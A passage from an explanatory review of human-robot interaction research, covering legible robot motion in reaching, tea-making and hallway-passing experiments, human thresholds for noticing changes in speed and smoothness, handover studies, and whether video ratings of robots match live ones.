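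They also failed to predict what people expected of HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach for the object, and got five different explanations. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A single cost function can't represent all of these expectations. People can partly learn what to expect of a robot's motion through practice, but the formula has to reflect what they expect now.

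Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. With the squared-speed cost, a computer can in some scenes keep improving the legibility score by making the robot swing out further and further, but a real observer would eventually conclude that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), therefore capped the cost. They tested seven versions of a dot's trajectory, from completely direct to wildly exaggerated, and got 297 usable answers from people who stopped the video when they felt ready to guess. Scores rose until the cap reached 40, then levelled off up to the highest cap tested, 320. The amount of exaggeration explained about 20% of the variation, a much stronger effect than in the first experiment.

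The researchers had expected the scores to fall again at the extreme, but their method hid this because people could choose when to answer. With the wildest trajectory, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so the researchers learned little about the confusing middle. In a follow-up, 90 people each saw exactly the first half of a trajectory. Those who saw the moderate version were more confident and more often right than those who saw the extreme one, who more often thought that the robot was heading for neither object. Experiments that let people choose when to answer may therefore miss the moments when they are confused.

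### Where the observer stands

The original formulas assume that the observer sees the robot's exact position. Someone watching the water delivery from far off to the side, at floor level, would see the woman and her brother in almost the same place and would hardly notice the robot swinging out. The calculated probability of 0.73 would therefore not apply to them.

In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa accounted for the observer's viewpoint by projecting the trajectory and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees and calculating the cost there. From a slightly raised position at the side, a more distant object appears higher in the image, so a robot arm reaching for it should exaggerate its motion upwards instead of sideways. In a test with a moving dot and 196 usable answers, this adjustment improved people's guesses (p = 0.040). However,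 it also led several people to think the dot was changing its mind when it came down towards the object near the end.

The adjustment made a larger difference for a simulated robot arm, which 278 people watched from the side or at an angle. They guessed correctly only 20% of the time when the arm's motion wasn't adjusted for their viewpoint, and 44% of the time when it was. If people were choosing between two objects, as in the paper's illustrations, random guesses would have been right 50% of the time. In that case the original motion misled people, and the adjustment only brought their accuracy close to chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

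The researchers also worked out how a robot should move when something blocks the observer's view. While the robot is hidden, the observer can estimate its position only from where it disappeared and how long ago. Exaggerated motion doesn't help the observer then, so the robot should go straight while hidden and exaggerate only where people can see it. Once it reappears, its hidden path no longer affects the observer's guess. In an experiment with 94 usable answers, a dot passed behind a screen with a small gap in it. A trajectory planned for the screen crossed the gap, while an ordinary legible trajectory missed it. People guessed about equally well with either trajectory at 6 and 18 seconds, but at 12 seconds those who had seen the dot in the gap did better.

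Testing a robot's legibility from only one camera angle is therefore risky. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano's *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) also found that viewing angle affected how legible an arm's motion was to people. A recording made from above may show a clear sideways signal that the person sitting beside the robot can't see.

### Making tea with a robot

In all of these experiments, the observers only had to guess. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had each of 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients.

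Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, which all took the same time. The legible and predictable versions came from the formulas above. The third, "functional" motion, only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The researchers generated several functional trajectories and chose the least legible, so the experiment doesn't show how an average functional trajectory would do. The comparison between legible and predictable motion is fairer.

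The researchers measured how long each person took to name the right colour or start reaching for the right ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people responded 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, as the theory predicts, because the direct path was already clear enough.

Knowing the goal earlier did not reliably help people finish earlier. Fifteen of the 18 people took less total time with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant. This may be because some people, as seen in the videos, worked out the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

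The participants also rated the robot's legibility, with items such as "It was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for." Their answers to the items were closely correlated (an alpha of 0.95), but the total score did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. On a seven-point scale, the rating for ease of prediction was 6.00 for predictable motion and, as expected, higher for legible motion, at 6.61. Participants also rated whether the robot could reason about how to make its goal easier to predict, and these ratings barely differed (5.11 against 5.27). Ratings of predictable motion were also so high that they left little room for improvement.

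Ratings of predictability were even less accurate. People tended to say the legible motion matched their expectations better, although it took a less direct path and they had practised with the predictable version. Some called the predictable motion inefficient, and one thought it had started towards the wrong cup. Ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. This is partly because people rated the functional motion low on both, which would produce a correlation even if they could distinguish the other two motions perfectly.

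Dragan and colleagues think that people found the legible motion made their job easier and then convinced themselves that they had expected it all along. To check, the researchers showed videos of the two motions to 16 people who did not have to make tea. In about 70% of their choices, these people picked the direct motion as the one that matched their expectations. The reported p-value of 0.025 must count more than one choice per person, since 11 people out of 16 would not be a significant majority. If this explanation is right, the people watching videos seem to have judged predictability more accurately than the people working with the robot, because they had no stake in the motion. This is the reverse of the usual assumption that being there makes people better judges.

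People did not feel safer with the legible motion than with the predictable motion. But 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall, so people can prefer legible motion even when they rate the two motions about equally legible.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

A person making tea can stand still and watch, but in a hallway the person and the robot are both moving, and each has to get out of the other's way. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, suggest that people in this situation need to know which side the robot will pass them on, not where it will end up.

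The researchers built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long and invited 45 people from a university, with an average age of 22. Each person walked back and forth, placing coloured stickers on a pad at each end, as if inspecting a factory. A slim wheeled robot always travelled in the opposite direction, at up to 0.33 m/s, so that they met head-on on every crossing. Everyone completed five rounds of about 80 seconds, one for each of these strategies:

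- **Destination:** The robot signalled which end of the hallway it was going to. Both ends lie straight ahead or straight behind, so in practice it drove directly down the hallway.
- **Fixed side:** The robot steered early towards the left or the right. The side was random and did not change during an encounter.
- **Adaptive side:** The robot predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
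- **Social momentum:** The robot watched which way the two of them were beginning to pass each other and exaggerated its motion in that direction. It made the widest and earliest sideways movements.
- **No legibility:** The robot avoided collisions and headed for its destination without trying to signal anything.

The destination strategy shows why the choice of goal matters. When the possible goals are the two ends of a corridor, the most efficient paths to them are very different, so the most predictable motion is also the most legible according to the formula. But that motion did not help people decide which way to step.

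After each round, people rated the robot's competence and their discomfort on the RoSAS questionnaire. They also rated their workload and their agreement with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". A motion-capture system recorded how the person and the robot moved.

From these recordings, the researchers calculated how early each potential collision was resolved. At every moment, they worked out how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. If Δ*p* is the difference between their positions and Δ*v* the difference between their velocities, this predicted distance is

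$$D = \lVert \Delta p + \tau\,\Delta v \rVert, \qquad \tau = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v\rVert^2}\right)$$

where τ is the time until they are closest. Suppose they are 3 m apart along the hallway and 0.3 m apart sideways, and both are moving straight ahead. The predicted distance is 0.3 m, so they will brush past each other or collide. When one of them veers away, the prediction rises. The conflict-resolution time is how long before the closest point the predicted distance rises above 0.8 m for good. A longer time means that they sorted out the encounter earlier.

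The average results were as follows. The last column shows how much of the avoidance came from the robot's own changes in speed or direction.

| Strategy | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict-resolution time (s) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
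| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

Signalling the passing side worked better than signalling the destination. People walked at about 1.1 m/s on average, so they and the robot approached each other at roughly 1.4 m/s. At that speed, they settled how to pass each other when they were about 2.3 m apart if the robot used social momentum, but only about 40 cm apart if it gave no signal. People also sped up and slowed down less with all three strategies that signalled a side than with the strategy that gave no signal.

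People thought the robot was significantly more competent when it used social momentum or the adaptive strategy than when it used any of the others. With the destination strategy, they complained that it "ignored my location", and found the task more mentally and physically demanding than with the two adaptive strategies. People rated the fixed-side robot exactly as competent as the one without legibility, even though they resolved their encounters with the fixed-side robot almost a second earlier. One person said it "didn't adapt to my walking style". People seem to have judged whether the robot was considerate, which is different from whether its motion was clear.

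When people were asked directly whether they could tell where the robot wanted to go, their answers did not differ significantly between the five strategies. This may be weaker evidence against self-report than it looks, because the robot always drove to the other end of the hallway and everyone could tell where it was going. Answers might have differed if people had been asked which side the robot would pass on.

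The behavioural measure has problems too. Conflict-resolution time improves whenever the robot moves aside early, even if the person hasn't understood anything. Social momentum produced the longest times, and it also made the robot do the largest share of the avoiding. But people still did most of the avoiding, so the robot's own movements are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers also chose this measure after seeing that the direct question showed nothing, so the result is exploratory. They did check that the ranking stayed the same with thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0 m.

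Local custom doesn't explain the result either. People and robot passed on the same side in 69% of all encounters, which suggests a shared habit. But the fixed-side robot followed this habit in only 51% of encounters, compared with 81% for the destination strategy and 76% for the no-legibility strategy. People still sorted out their encounters with the fixed-side robot much earlier, so an early signal seems to have helped even when it pointed to the less common side.

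#### When people are distracted

Pedestrians are often distracted. Goyal and colleagues account for this by dividing every cost in the formula by a number λ, which is larger for less attentive people. In the example with the glass of water, a λ of 2 would lower the observer's probability at the outer point from 0.73 to 0.62. As λ grows, the observer comes closer to guessing at random. An inattentive person should therefore learn less from a legible robot's motion, unless the robot exaggerates its motion more.

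To find out, the researchers recruited another 45 people, who listened to spoken passages through earbuds and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Each person met the robot under three conditions: social momentum, the adaptive side strategy and no legibility. The tasks did distract people, who reported about twice as much mental demand as the first group (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 against 1.11 m/s).

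This time, none of the ratings differed significantly between the strategies, but people's walking still did. People resolved encounters 2.35 seconds ahead with social momentum, 1.78 seconds ahead with the adaptive strategy and 0.81 seconds ahead without legibility, and all of these differences were significant. People, especially the faster walkers, also walked more smoothly with social momentum than without legibility.

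When Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of the strategies on any measure, including the ratings. The distracted group's ratings did vary less, which could mean that distraction stopped people from noticing differences they still reacted to, and Goyal and colleagues suggest something similar. The ratings may have become less sensitive, or the second study may have missed a difference that was still there. The behavioural result is more secure because it appeared in both groups.

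The distracted group also resolved encounters earlier than the first group with every strategy, even without legibility. Perhaps people who knew they weren't paying full attention gave the robot more room. The robot moved at less than half of normal walking speed, so missing a signal mattered less than it would have with a faster robot.

### A guess, a rating or behaviour?

Asking people to guess where a robot is going is the most direct way to measure legibility, and each guess can be marked right or wrong. Wallkotter and colleagues call this measure, the share of people who guess correctly from part of a trajectory, the "gold standard". They collected such guesses for a fixed set of arm movements and then checked how well ten published formulas ranked the same movements. This is fairer than the usual test, in which researchers compare one trajectory made with their own formula against one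 made with a rival's. It also avoids the 45 separate experiments needed to compare ten formulas in pairs.

Legibility includes people's confidence in their predictions as well as their accuracy. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of the four-legged robot Spot and asked what it would do next. Without any signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the six options. When the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its limbs, this rose to about 44%, but confidence fell from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and people did not trust the robot significantly more. Ratings alone would have suggested that the body language did nothing or made things slightly worse. Written messages on the robot worked far better than any movement, with about 88% of answers correct and higher confidence,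 so motion is often not the clearest way for a robot to show what it will do.

Ratings and behaviour can also agree. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot predicted which object they wanted and helped them reach it. When the arm moved in a way that made the prediction obvious, people understood it better and put less effort into steering. They had a good reason to pay attention to the arm's motion, since they could let go of the joystick once they saw that the prediction was correct, whereas a pedestrian only needs to get past the robot.

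People's behaviour tells us most about where they think a robot is going when different beliefs would lead them to act differently. Someone who reaches for the ingredients that go with the blue cup clearly believes that the robot is fetching that cup. But when someone passes a robot in a hallway with plenty of room, they may have understood early where it was going, or the robot may have moved out of their way. Smooth walking is therefore better evidence that a robot is easy to share a hallway with than that people can tell where it is going.

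The best way to test legibility itself is to stop the motion early, ask people to guess something they need to know, and record how confident they are. Observing people's behaviour is a better way to test whether legibility helps them in a real encounter, and it can reveal effects that they don't report. Asking people to rate how clear the robot's intentions were is the weakest of the three methods. These ratings missed differences in both the tea and hallway experiments, and people confused clarity with how helpful or considerate the robot seemed.

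People watching a recording can provide the guesses, as long as it shows what someone near the robot would see and stops before the goal is obvious. Ordinary pairwise comparisons instead show both trajectories from start to finish, so people already know where the robot went when they choose. They can judge whether it took the path they would have expected, but not whether they could have guessed its goal. Their choices may then favour predictable motion over legible motion, even though legible motion can draw more informative feedback from people teaching a robot, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*.

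## How small a difference in speed or smoothness do people notice?

People can deliberately choose the smoother of two robot motions only if they can tell which one is smoother. Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect the just noticeable difference. To measure it for speed, they show someone two moving objects, ask which was faster, and vary the difference in speed over many trials. Someone who sees no difference will guess right half of the time, so researchers often set the threshold at the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time. Accuracy falls gradually below that threshold, so people still do better than chance when the difference is slightly smaller.

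Weber's law holds that the just noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting value:

$$\Delta v = k\,v$$

Here *v* is the speed, Δ*v* is the smallest noticeable change in it, and *k* is the Weber fraction. If *k* is 6%, people can just tell a robot moving at 0.50 m/s from one moving at 0.53 m/s. If the first robot moves at 1 m/s, they would not notice a difference of 3 cm/s, and the second would have to move at 1.06 m/s.

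### Thresholds for speed

*Speed change discrimination for motion in depth* (Lee, Ales and Harris, 2019) cites experiments in which people could distinguish sideways speeds that differed by only 5–7%. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* (López-Moliner, 2025) suggests that such low figures often come from a few highly trained observers, and that 15–30% may be more typical of the general population. For someone who needs a 25% difference, the smallest noticeable increase from 0.50 m/s would be to about 0.63 m/s. Tests that rely on conscious judgements may underestimate how precisely people see speed, because many find it hard to say which of two speeds was higher.

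Weber's law fails for slow motion. Vision researchers measure speed as an angle at the eye, and a robot crossing 3 m in front of someone at 1 m/s moves at about 19 degrees per second. Lee and colleagues report that people discriminate speeds best between 4 and 64 degrees per second, and that the smallest difference they can detect rises to about 18% at half a degree per second. At 3 m, 4 degrees per second is about 21 cm/s and half a degree per second is about 2.6 cm/s, so people are worst at judging a robot's speed just before it stops.

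Robots often come straight towards people, which may make their speed harder to judge. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, thresholds were 1.8 times as high for approaching motion as for sideways motion. López-Moliner estimated precision from eye movements instead of people's answers, and found a much smaller gap when the motion was predictable. *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival* found that, in a laboratory simulation of crossing a road, people could on average distinguish approaching vehicles whose speeds differed by about 18 km/h, although this varied widely between individuals.

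### Why acceleration is harder to see

In *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns* (Mueller and Timney, 2016), seven practised observers watched two patterns of moving dots, one after the other, for three-quarters of a second each. One pattern moved at a constant 10 degrees per second, and the other sped up or slowed down around the same average. When the dots moved sideways, observers needed an acceleration of 5.1 to 5.5 degrees per second squared to identify the changing pattern 75% of the time. Over three-quarters of a second, that is a change of about 40% of the average speed, such as from 8 to 12 degrees per second. For a robot crossing 3 m away, the equivalent would be speeding up from 0.42 to 0.63 m/s in the same time. When the dots streamed outwards or inwards, a change of 26–30% was enough.

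In other experiments, the smallest noticeable change in speed ranged from about 20% to threefold, depending on the task. The most recent work still treats acceleration as harder to perceive than speed. In Dalmaso, Dalla Bona and Vicovaro's *Changing speed along the mental line* (2026), people watched dots whose speed changed continuously for up to four seconds. They confused speeding up with slowing down in about 10% of trials and took about two seconds to answer. The researchers excluded six of the 68 participants for answering correctly less than half the time.

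One likely reason is that the visual system averages speed over a short period, which blurs changes within a single movement. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Snowden and Braddick in which people noticed a 6% difference when a pause separated the two speeds, but needed a difference of about 30% when one speed followed the other within a single movement. Motion-sensitive areas of the brain also contain neurons tuned to particular speeds, but researchers have not found any tuned to acceleration.

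People also have fewer other clues to acceleration than to speed. If two robots drive the same route at different speeds, someone can identify the faster one from its shorter travel time alone. Travel time doesn't help them distinguish two robots that take equally long but brake differently.

This matters for smooth motion because a smoother trajectory often has the same path and duration as a rougher one. Suppose a robot hand moves 60 cm towards someone. In one version it speeds up at a constant rate until halfway and then slows down at the same rate. In the other it follows the minimum-jerk trajectory, which minimizes the total squared jerk. If both movements take the same time, the hands are never more than about 1.3 cm apart, and their top speeds differ by less than 7%. The jerk is very different because the first hand's acceleration changes abruptly at the start, middle and end, but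 a viewer would have to detect this from small differences in position and speed. These thresholds apply only to sight, and someone whom the robot touches or carries can also feel acceleration.

Attention also makes a large difference to which changes in speed people notice. In *Sensitivity to Acceleration in the Human Early Visual System* (Nakayama and Motoyoshi, 2017), four observers judged which of two drifting sets of stripes was changing speed. They noticed slow changes well when the stripes were easy to follow. When the window was too short to follow the stripes, or a letter-reading task distracted them, they became less sensitive to slow changes and were best at detecting changes that repeated about once or twice a second. The researchers conclude that early vision responds directly to changes in speed, but that noticing slow changes depends on following the object attentively. If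 this carries over to robots, someone busy with a task may miss a gentle slowdown but notice a robot that falters every second.

### Two ways to hand over an object

A robot experiment shows how much instructions can change what people report noticing. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (Rasch, Wachsmuth and König, 2018) compared two ways for a robot to hold out an object. In the linear model, each joint moved directly from its starting angle to its final one. In the other model, which imitated human arms, the elbow first drew the object in and then extended it towards the person. The two differed in the arm's path as well as its timing, and Rasch and colleagues chose a version with a pronounced elbow movement to make the difference easier to see.

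Twenty-five people watched the humanoid Pepper and a small industrial arm demonstrate the movements. They stood half a metre from each robot and could move around for a better view. The procedure description doesn't mention anyone taking the object, so these people were closer to watchers than to participants in a handover.

In the first phase, participants were told only that the robot wanted to hand over an object. Fifteen people saw each robot perform one model twice and then the other twice, while a control group of ten saw the linear model four times. They then answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed any difference and which movement looked more human.

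Before the second phase, everyone received the same instruction: "Note the differences in the movements of the arm and joints" (translated from German), with the shoulder and elbow as examples. They were also asked to see which movement looked more human, but were not told what the differences were. The robots repeated their demonstrations, and people answered the same questions again, plus a new one about how safe they had felt.

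The average ratings of how much the movements differed were:

| Group and robot | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both models, humanoid | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Saw both models, industrial arm | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| Saw one model, humanoid | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Saw one model, industrial arm | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the first phase, ten of the 15 people who saw both models on the humanoid reported no difference, and two reported a minor one. After the instruction, 14 reported a difference, so it had been large enough for them to see in the first phase. On the industrial arm, whose joints made the two models look less alike, people noticed the difference without the instruction.

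People probably didn't report differences just to be agreeable, even though the instruction implied that there were some, because the control group heard the same instruction and reported almost none. But the experiment doesn't show that the instruction alone was responsible. By the second phase, people had also seen the movements once and knew from the questionnaire what they would be asked. Separating these causes would have required another group that saw both models again without the instruction.

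Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, tested real handovers. Thirty-two people each took three objects from a robot arm under each of four motion models. Three were variations on minimum jerk, and the fourth followed part of an ellipse fitted to human movements. Neither the ten ratings nor the times at which people reached for the object and took it differed significantly between the models. When asked afterwards, participants commonly said they hadn't perceived any difference.

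So the ratings were probably alike because people didn't notice the differences. But nobody told them what to look for, and they had to compare the models from memory. The arm also took four seconds to reach them, while a handover between people takes about 1.2 seconds. A faster arm might have made the models easier to tell apart.

### A robot that starts and stops gently

Animators often make characters start slowly, speed up, and slow down gradually before stopping, a technique called "slow in, slow out". In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019) tested whether this improves people's impressions of a wheeled robot, compared with the usual linear profile, in which speed rises and falls at a constant rate.

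The experiment took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each of 38 people, aged 18 to 80, pretended to be helping a friend clean up. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s drove over from the kitchen, and the participant put a cup in its basket. Everyone did this four times, twice with each profile, and filled in the Godspeed questionnaires after each run. To keep attention off the motion, the researchers told participants they were interested in how the robot performed the handover.

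| Godspeed scale (1–5) | Linear | Slow in, slow out |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| Lifelike | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Likeable | 3.59 | 3.71 |
| Intelligent | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Perceived safety | 3.93 | 3.98 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. That doesn't show that people are indifferent to gentle starts and stops, partly because the robot's two profiles were less distinct than planned. Its momentum also smoothed the linear profile, and its turns and torso movements were the same in both conditions.

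The robot's navigation system also sometimes classified the robot as stuck and made it rotate on the spot. This happened in 17 of the 76 gentle runs but only 4 of the 76 linear ones, and many participants commented on it. It may explain why people rated the gentle robot as slightly less predictable (3.70 against 3.96), and it could have hidden a small benefit of gentle motion on other scales.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too subtle to notice during a task, or that Godspeed may be the wrong questionnaire to detect it. Participants generally watched the robot while it moved, but the published results contain only the Godspeed scores, which can't show whether anyone noticed its two ways of driving.

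### Choosing between levels of jerk

People are much more likely to notice a difference when they see two motions at the same time. Hirose et al. (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, showed 22 people nine animations of a robot hand closing its index finger, ranging from the minimum-jerk trajectory to a very shaky one. Two animations played side by side in a loop, and people chose the one they found "most natural". Each person judged every pair twice, for a total of 72 choices.

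People generally chose smoother movements, but the most popular version had about as much jerk as a real human finger, two and a half times as much as the smoothest (minimum-jerk) version, which came second. The difference in popularity between these two was not reliable. People may have liked them equally or been unable to tell them apart, and the choices alone don't show which.

Nine other people made the same comparisons in virtual reality, where they could turn the hands and look at them from any angle. They preferred a slightly rougher version than the first group had, and there was much stronger statistical evidence that preference fell at maximum smoothness. This suggests that they could see differences among the smoother versions, since otherwise they would have had no reason to favour the rougher ones. A reward function that always penalises jerk would therefore not match these people's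 preferences at the smooth end of the scale.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate jerk. The researchers made the movement rougher by adding random wobbles to the finger's path, which also changed its position and speed. They made only one trajectory for each level, so people may have liked or disliked a particular wobble.

It is also unclear what people meant by "natural", because Hirose et al. did not ask about their criteria. Some seem to have preferred very shaky versions, perhaps because they thought a robot hand would naturally move that way. Naturalness is also different from comfort, so these judgments may not show how comfortable people would be taking a glass of water from the hand, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

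### Noticing, naming and being influenced

People can notice that two motions differ without being able to say how. After the second phase of the handover experiment, 14 of the 15 people reported a difference between the humanoid's movements. When the researchers asked how they had recognised the more human movement, seven said only that the sequence was more like a person's, while five named the extension of the arm at the end. People can also name the wrong feature. In Joosse and colleagues' study, mismatched engine noise made the robot seem to approach too fast.

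A motion feature may also influence people who don't notice it. Testing this requires measuring the feature's effect without asking about the motion. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing (2018)*, a robot arm carried a cup at different speeds, sometimes pausing on the way, and people guessed what was in the cup. Their guesses could depend on the timing even if they never mentioned it.

Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, had 24 people use a hand-held tool to take a small peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. The arm moved with minimum jerk, at constant speed, at constant acceleration or in two bursts. People performed better when the motion was smooth, and the benefit seemed to come mainly from how the arm slowed down just before they took the peg. We can't tell from their performance whether they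 noticed the differences in motion. Calvert and colleagues may have found no effect on timing because most of their models were versions of minimum jerk.

A person's eye and hand movements can reflect different information about the same motion. In Kreyenmeier, Kämmer and colleagues' *Humans Can Track But Fail to Predict Accelerating Objects* (2022), people followed a disk with their eyes until it disappeared behind a bar, then tapped where and when they expected it to reappear. Their eyes followed the disk's acceleration accurately, but they timed their taps as if it had continued at the last speed they saw. Someone who looks away from a braking robot may similarly expect it to arrive sooner than it does.

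Practice can reduce such errors, but just watching apparently does not. Brenner, Abalo Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *How Can People Be so Good at Intercepting Accelerating Objects*, found that people's taps quickly improved when a target slowed down in the same way on successive attempts. People who had only watched several such targets tapped as if they had never seen one. They seem to have learned by correcting their own mistakes, without getting better at seeing acceleration.

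### What it can mean when ratings don't differ

Suppose the robot with the glass of water brakes gently on some deliveries and sharply on others, and the woman gives both the same comfort rating. She may have noticed the difference and not minded. The difference may have been too small for her to notice, at least while she was thinking about the water. Or she may have noticed and minded, but the questionnaire had no item for what bothered her. The choice of scale can matter. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, people found an arm that slowed down near them more hesitant, but their reported workload did not change.

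Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the same people in several ways. They should start with ordinary deliveries and not mention braking, because a warning could change what people notice, as it may have in the handover experiment. During these deliveries, they would collect comfort ratings and record behaviour, such as when people reach for the glass or lean back. They would also include a few deliveries with very hard braking, to check that the ratings change when the difference is obvious.

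Next, people would experience pairs of deliveries and choose which they would rather have again. Only after that would the researchers mention the braking and test whether people can detect it. In each trial the robot would make three deliveries, two of them identical, and people would have to pick the odd one out. Someone who can't tell will be right a third of the time. By varying the difference in braking, the researchers could find each person's threshold. If ratings stay the same, the other results would point to different explanations:

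| Can people pick the odd one out? | Do their choices or behaviour differ? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They can detect the difference but don't care about it |
| No | No | The difference is below their threshold |
| Yes | Yes | They care, but the rating scale misses it |
| No | Yes | The difference influences them unnoticed, and the scale misses it |

People are told what varies before they take the odd-one-out test, so a "yes" shows only that they can detect the difference when they look for it. Testing a second group without telling them what varies would show how much the result depends on the warning. Each "no" would also need enough people for an equivalence test, since otherwise it might only mean that the study was too small.

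None of the robot experiments above made all of these measurements. Rasch and colleagues came close, but they asked about safety only after telling people to look for differences. By then, people had noticed the difference between the two models on both robots. They felt safer with the human-like model on the industrial arm (3.8 against 3.33), but the difference was not significant on the humanoid (4.4 against 4.27), where ratings were already high. If the researchers had also asked about safety in the first phase, they could have seen whether the humanoid's motion affected people who reported no difference.

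## Do people who watch a video rate a robot as people in the room do?

Many experiments on robot motion use recordings, because hundreds of people can watch a recording, while only a few each day can see a real robot in person. How much using video matters depends on what the ratings are for. An engineer choosing between two ways for a robot to approach an armchair only needs to know which one people would rate higher. To decide whether the better one is comfortable enough, she also needs the rating itself to be accurate. To decide whether halving the robot's speed is worth the delay, she needs to know how much the ratings would change.

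These needs correspond to three kinds of agreement between live and video ratings. The ratings agree in ranking if both put the motions in the same order, in average if their overall level is the same, and in sensitivity if a change in the motion shifts both by the same amount.

Suppose the robot with the glass of water stops at three different distances from the armchair. One group of people take turns in the armchair and rate their comfort from 1 to 7, while three other groups each watch a different recording. The numbers are invented:

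| Stopping distance | In the armchair | Recording A | Recording B | Recording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 m | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 m | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

People who watch recording A rate every stop one point more comfortable than people in the room do, but the order of the stops and the differences between them are the same. Ratings of recording B match the room's order and average but show much less effect of distance. Ratings of recording C match the average and the size of the gap, but the viewers prefer a different distance. A researcher who compared only the averages would accept B and C and reject A, even though A is probably the most useful of the three.

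Low sensitivity also makes individual answers less reliable. If each rating varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, people in the armchair would rate the 1.2 m stop above the 0.4 m stop 99.8% of the time, but viewers of recording B would do so only 76% of the time.

Most comparisons of live and video ratings also mix the effect of the screen with the effect of not taking part, because the people in the room interact with the robot while the viewers watch someone else do it. To isolate the effect of the screen, researchers would have to compare the viewers with people who are in the room but only watch.

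### Where people want a robot to come from

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) reports a pilot experiment in which a robot brought a television remote control to 15 seated people from the front, the left and the right. Everyone also watched recordings of the robot making the same deliveries to an actor. The recordings began with a view of the whole room and switched to the actor's own view as the robot came close. Half the people saw the recordings before the live deliveries.

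Fourteen people named a favourite approach direction both in person and on video. Each time, seven chose the right, six the left and one the front. Only eight of the 14 (57%) made the same choice both times, compared with the 44% expected from these totals if the two choices were unrelated. So a group can give the same ranking live and on video even when many of its members do not, in this case probably because few people cared much whether the robot came from the left or the right.

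People were more consistent about the direction they liked least (11 of 13 gave the same answer), but nearly everyone picked the front, so 74% would have matched by chance. The clearest agreement was about speed, which 13 of the 15 judged the same way both times, as either about right or too slow, compared with 47% expected by chance. They may have remembered their first answer, though.

Judgements of where the robot stopped matched between the room and the video for 60% to 80% of people, depending on the direction. Some people in the room had stretched out their legs, so the real robot stopped at their feet, too far away for them to reach the remote control, whereas a viewer's legs couldn't affect where the robot stopped in the video.

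The same group then ran a larger comparison with 42 people in a rented apartment. A robot brought a snack to people who were sitting at a table, sitting in the open, standing in the open or standing against a wall. Each person tried two of these situations, both live and on video, so 21 people judged each one. Their comfort ratings did not differ significantly between live and video. For people standing against a wall, the average ratings from 1 to 5 were:

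| Direction of approach | Live | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Front left | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Front right | 4.19 | 4.29 |

Live and video ratings seem to agree well in all three ways. The directions rank in the same order, their average ratings are close, and the gap between the best and worst directions is 0.86 live and 0.67 on video. For each of the three directions, people who gave high comfort ratings live also tended to do so on video.

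Live and video ratings agreed less closely at the table, where the average for the approach from the front left was 4.40 live and 3.88 on video. This difference was not significant either, but with 21 people an equivalence test could reliably have ruled out only shifts larger than about 0.64 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people rank the approaches similarly live and on video than that their average ratings match.

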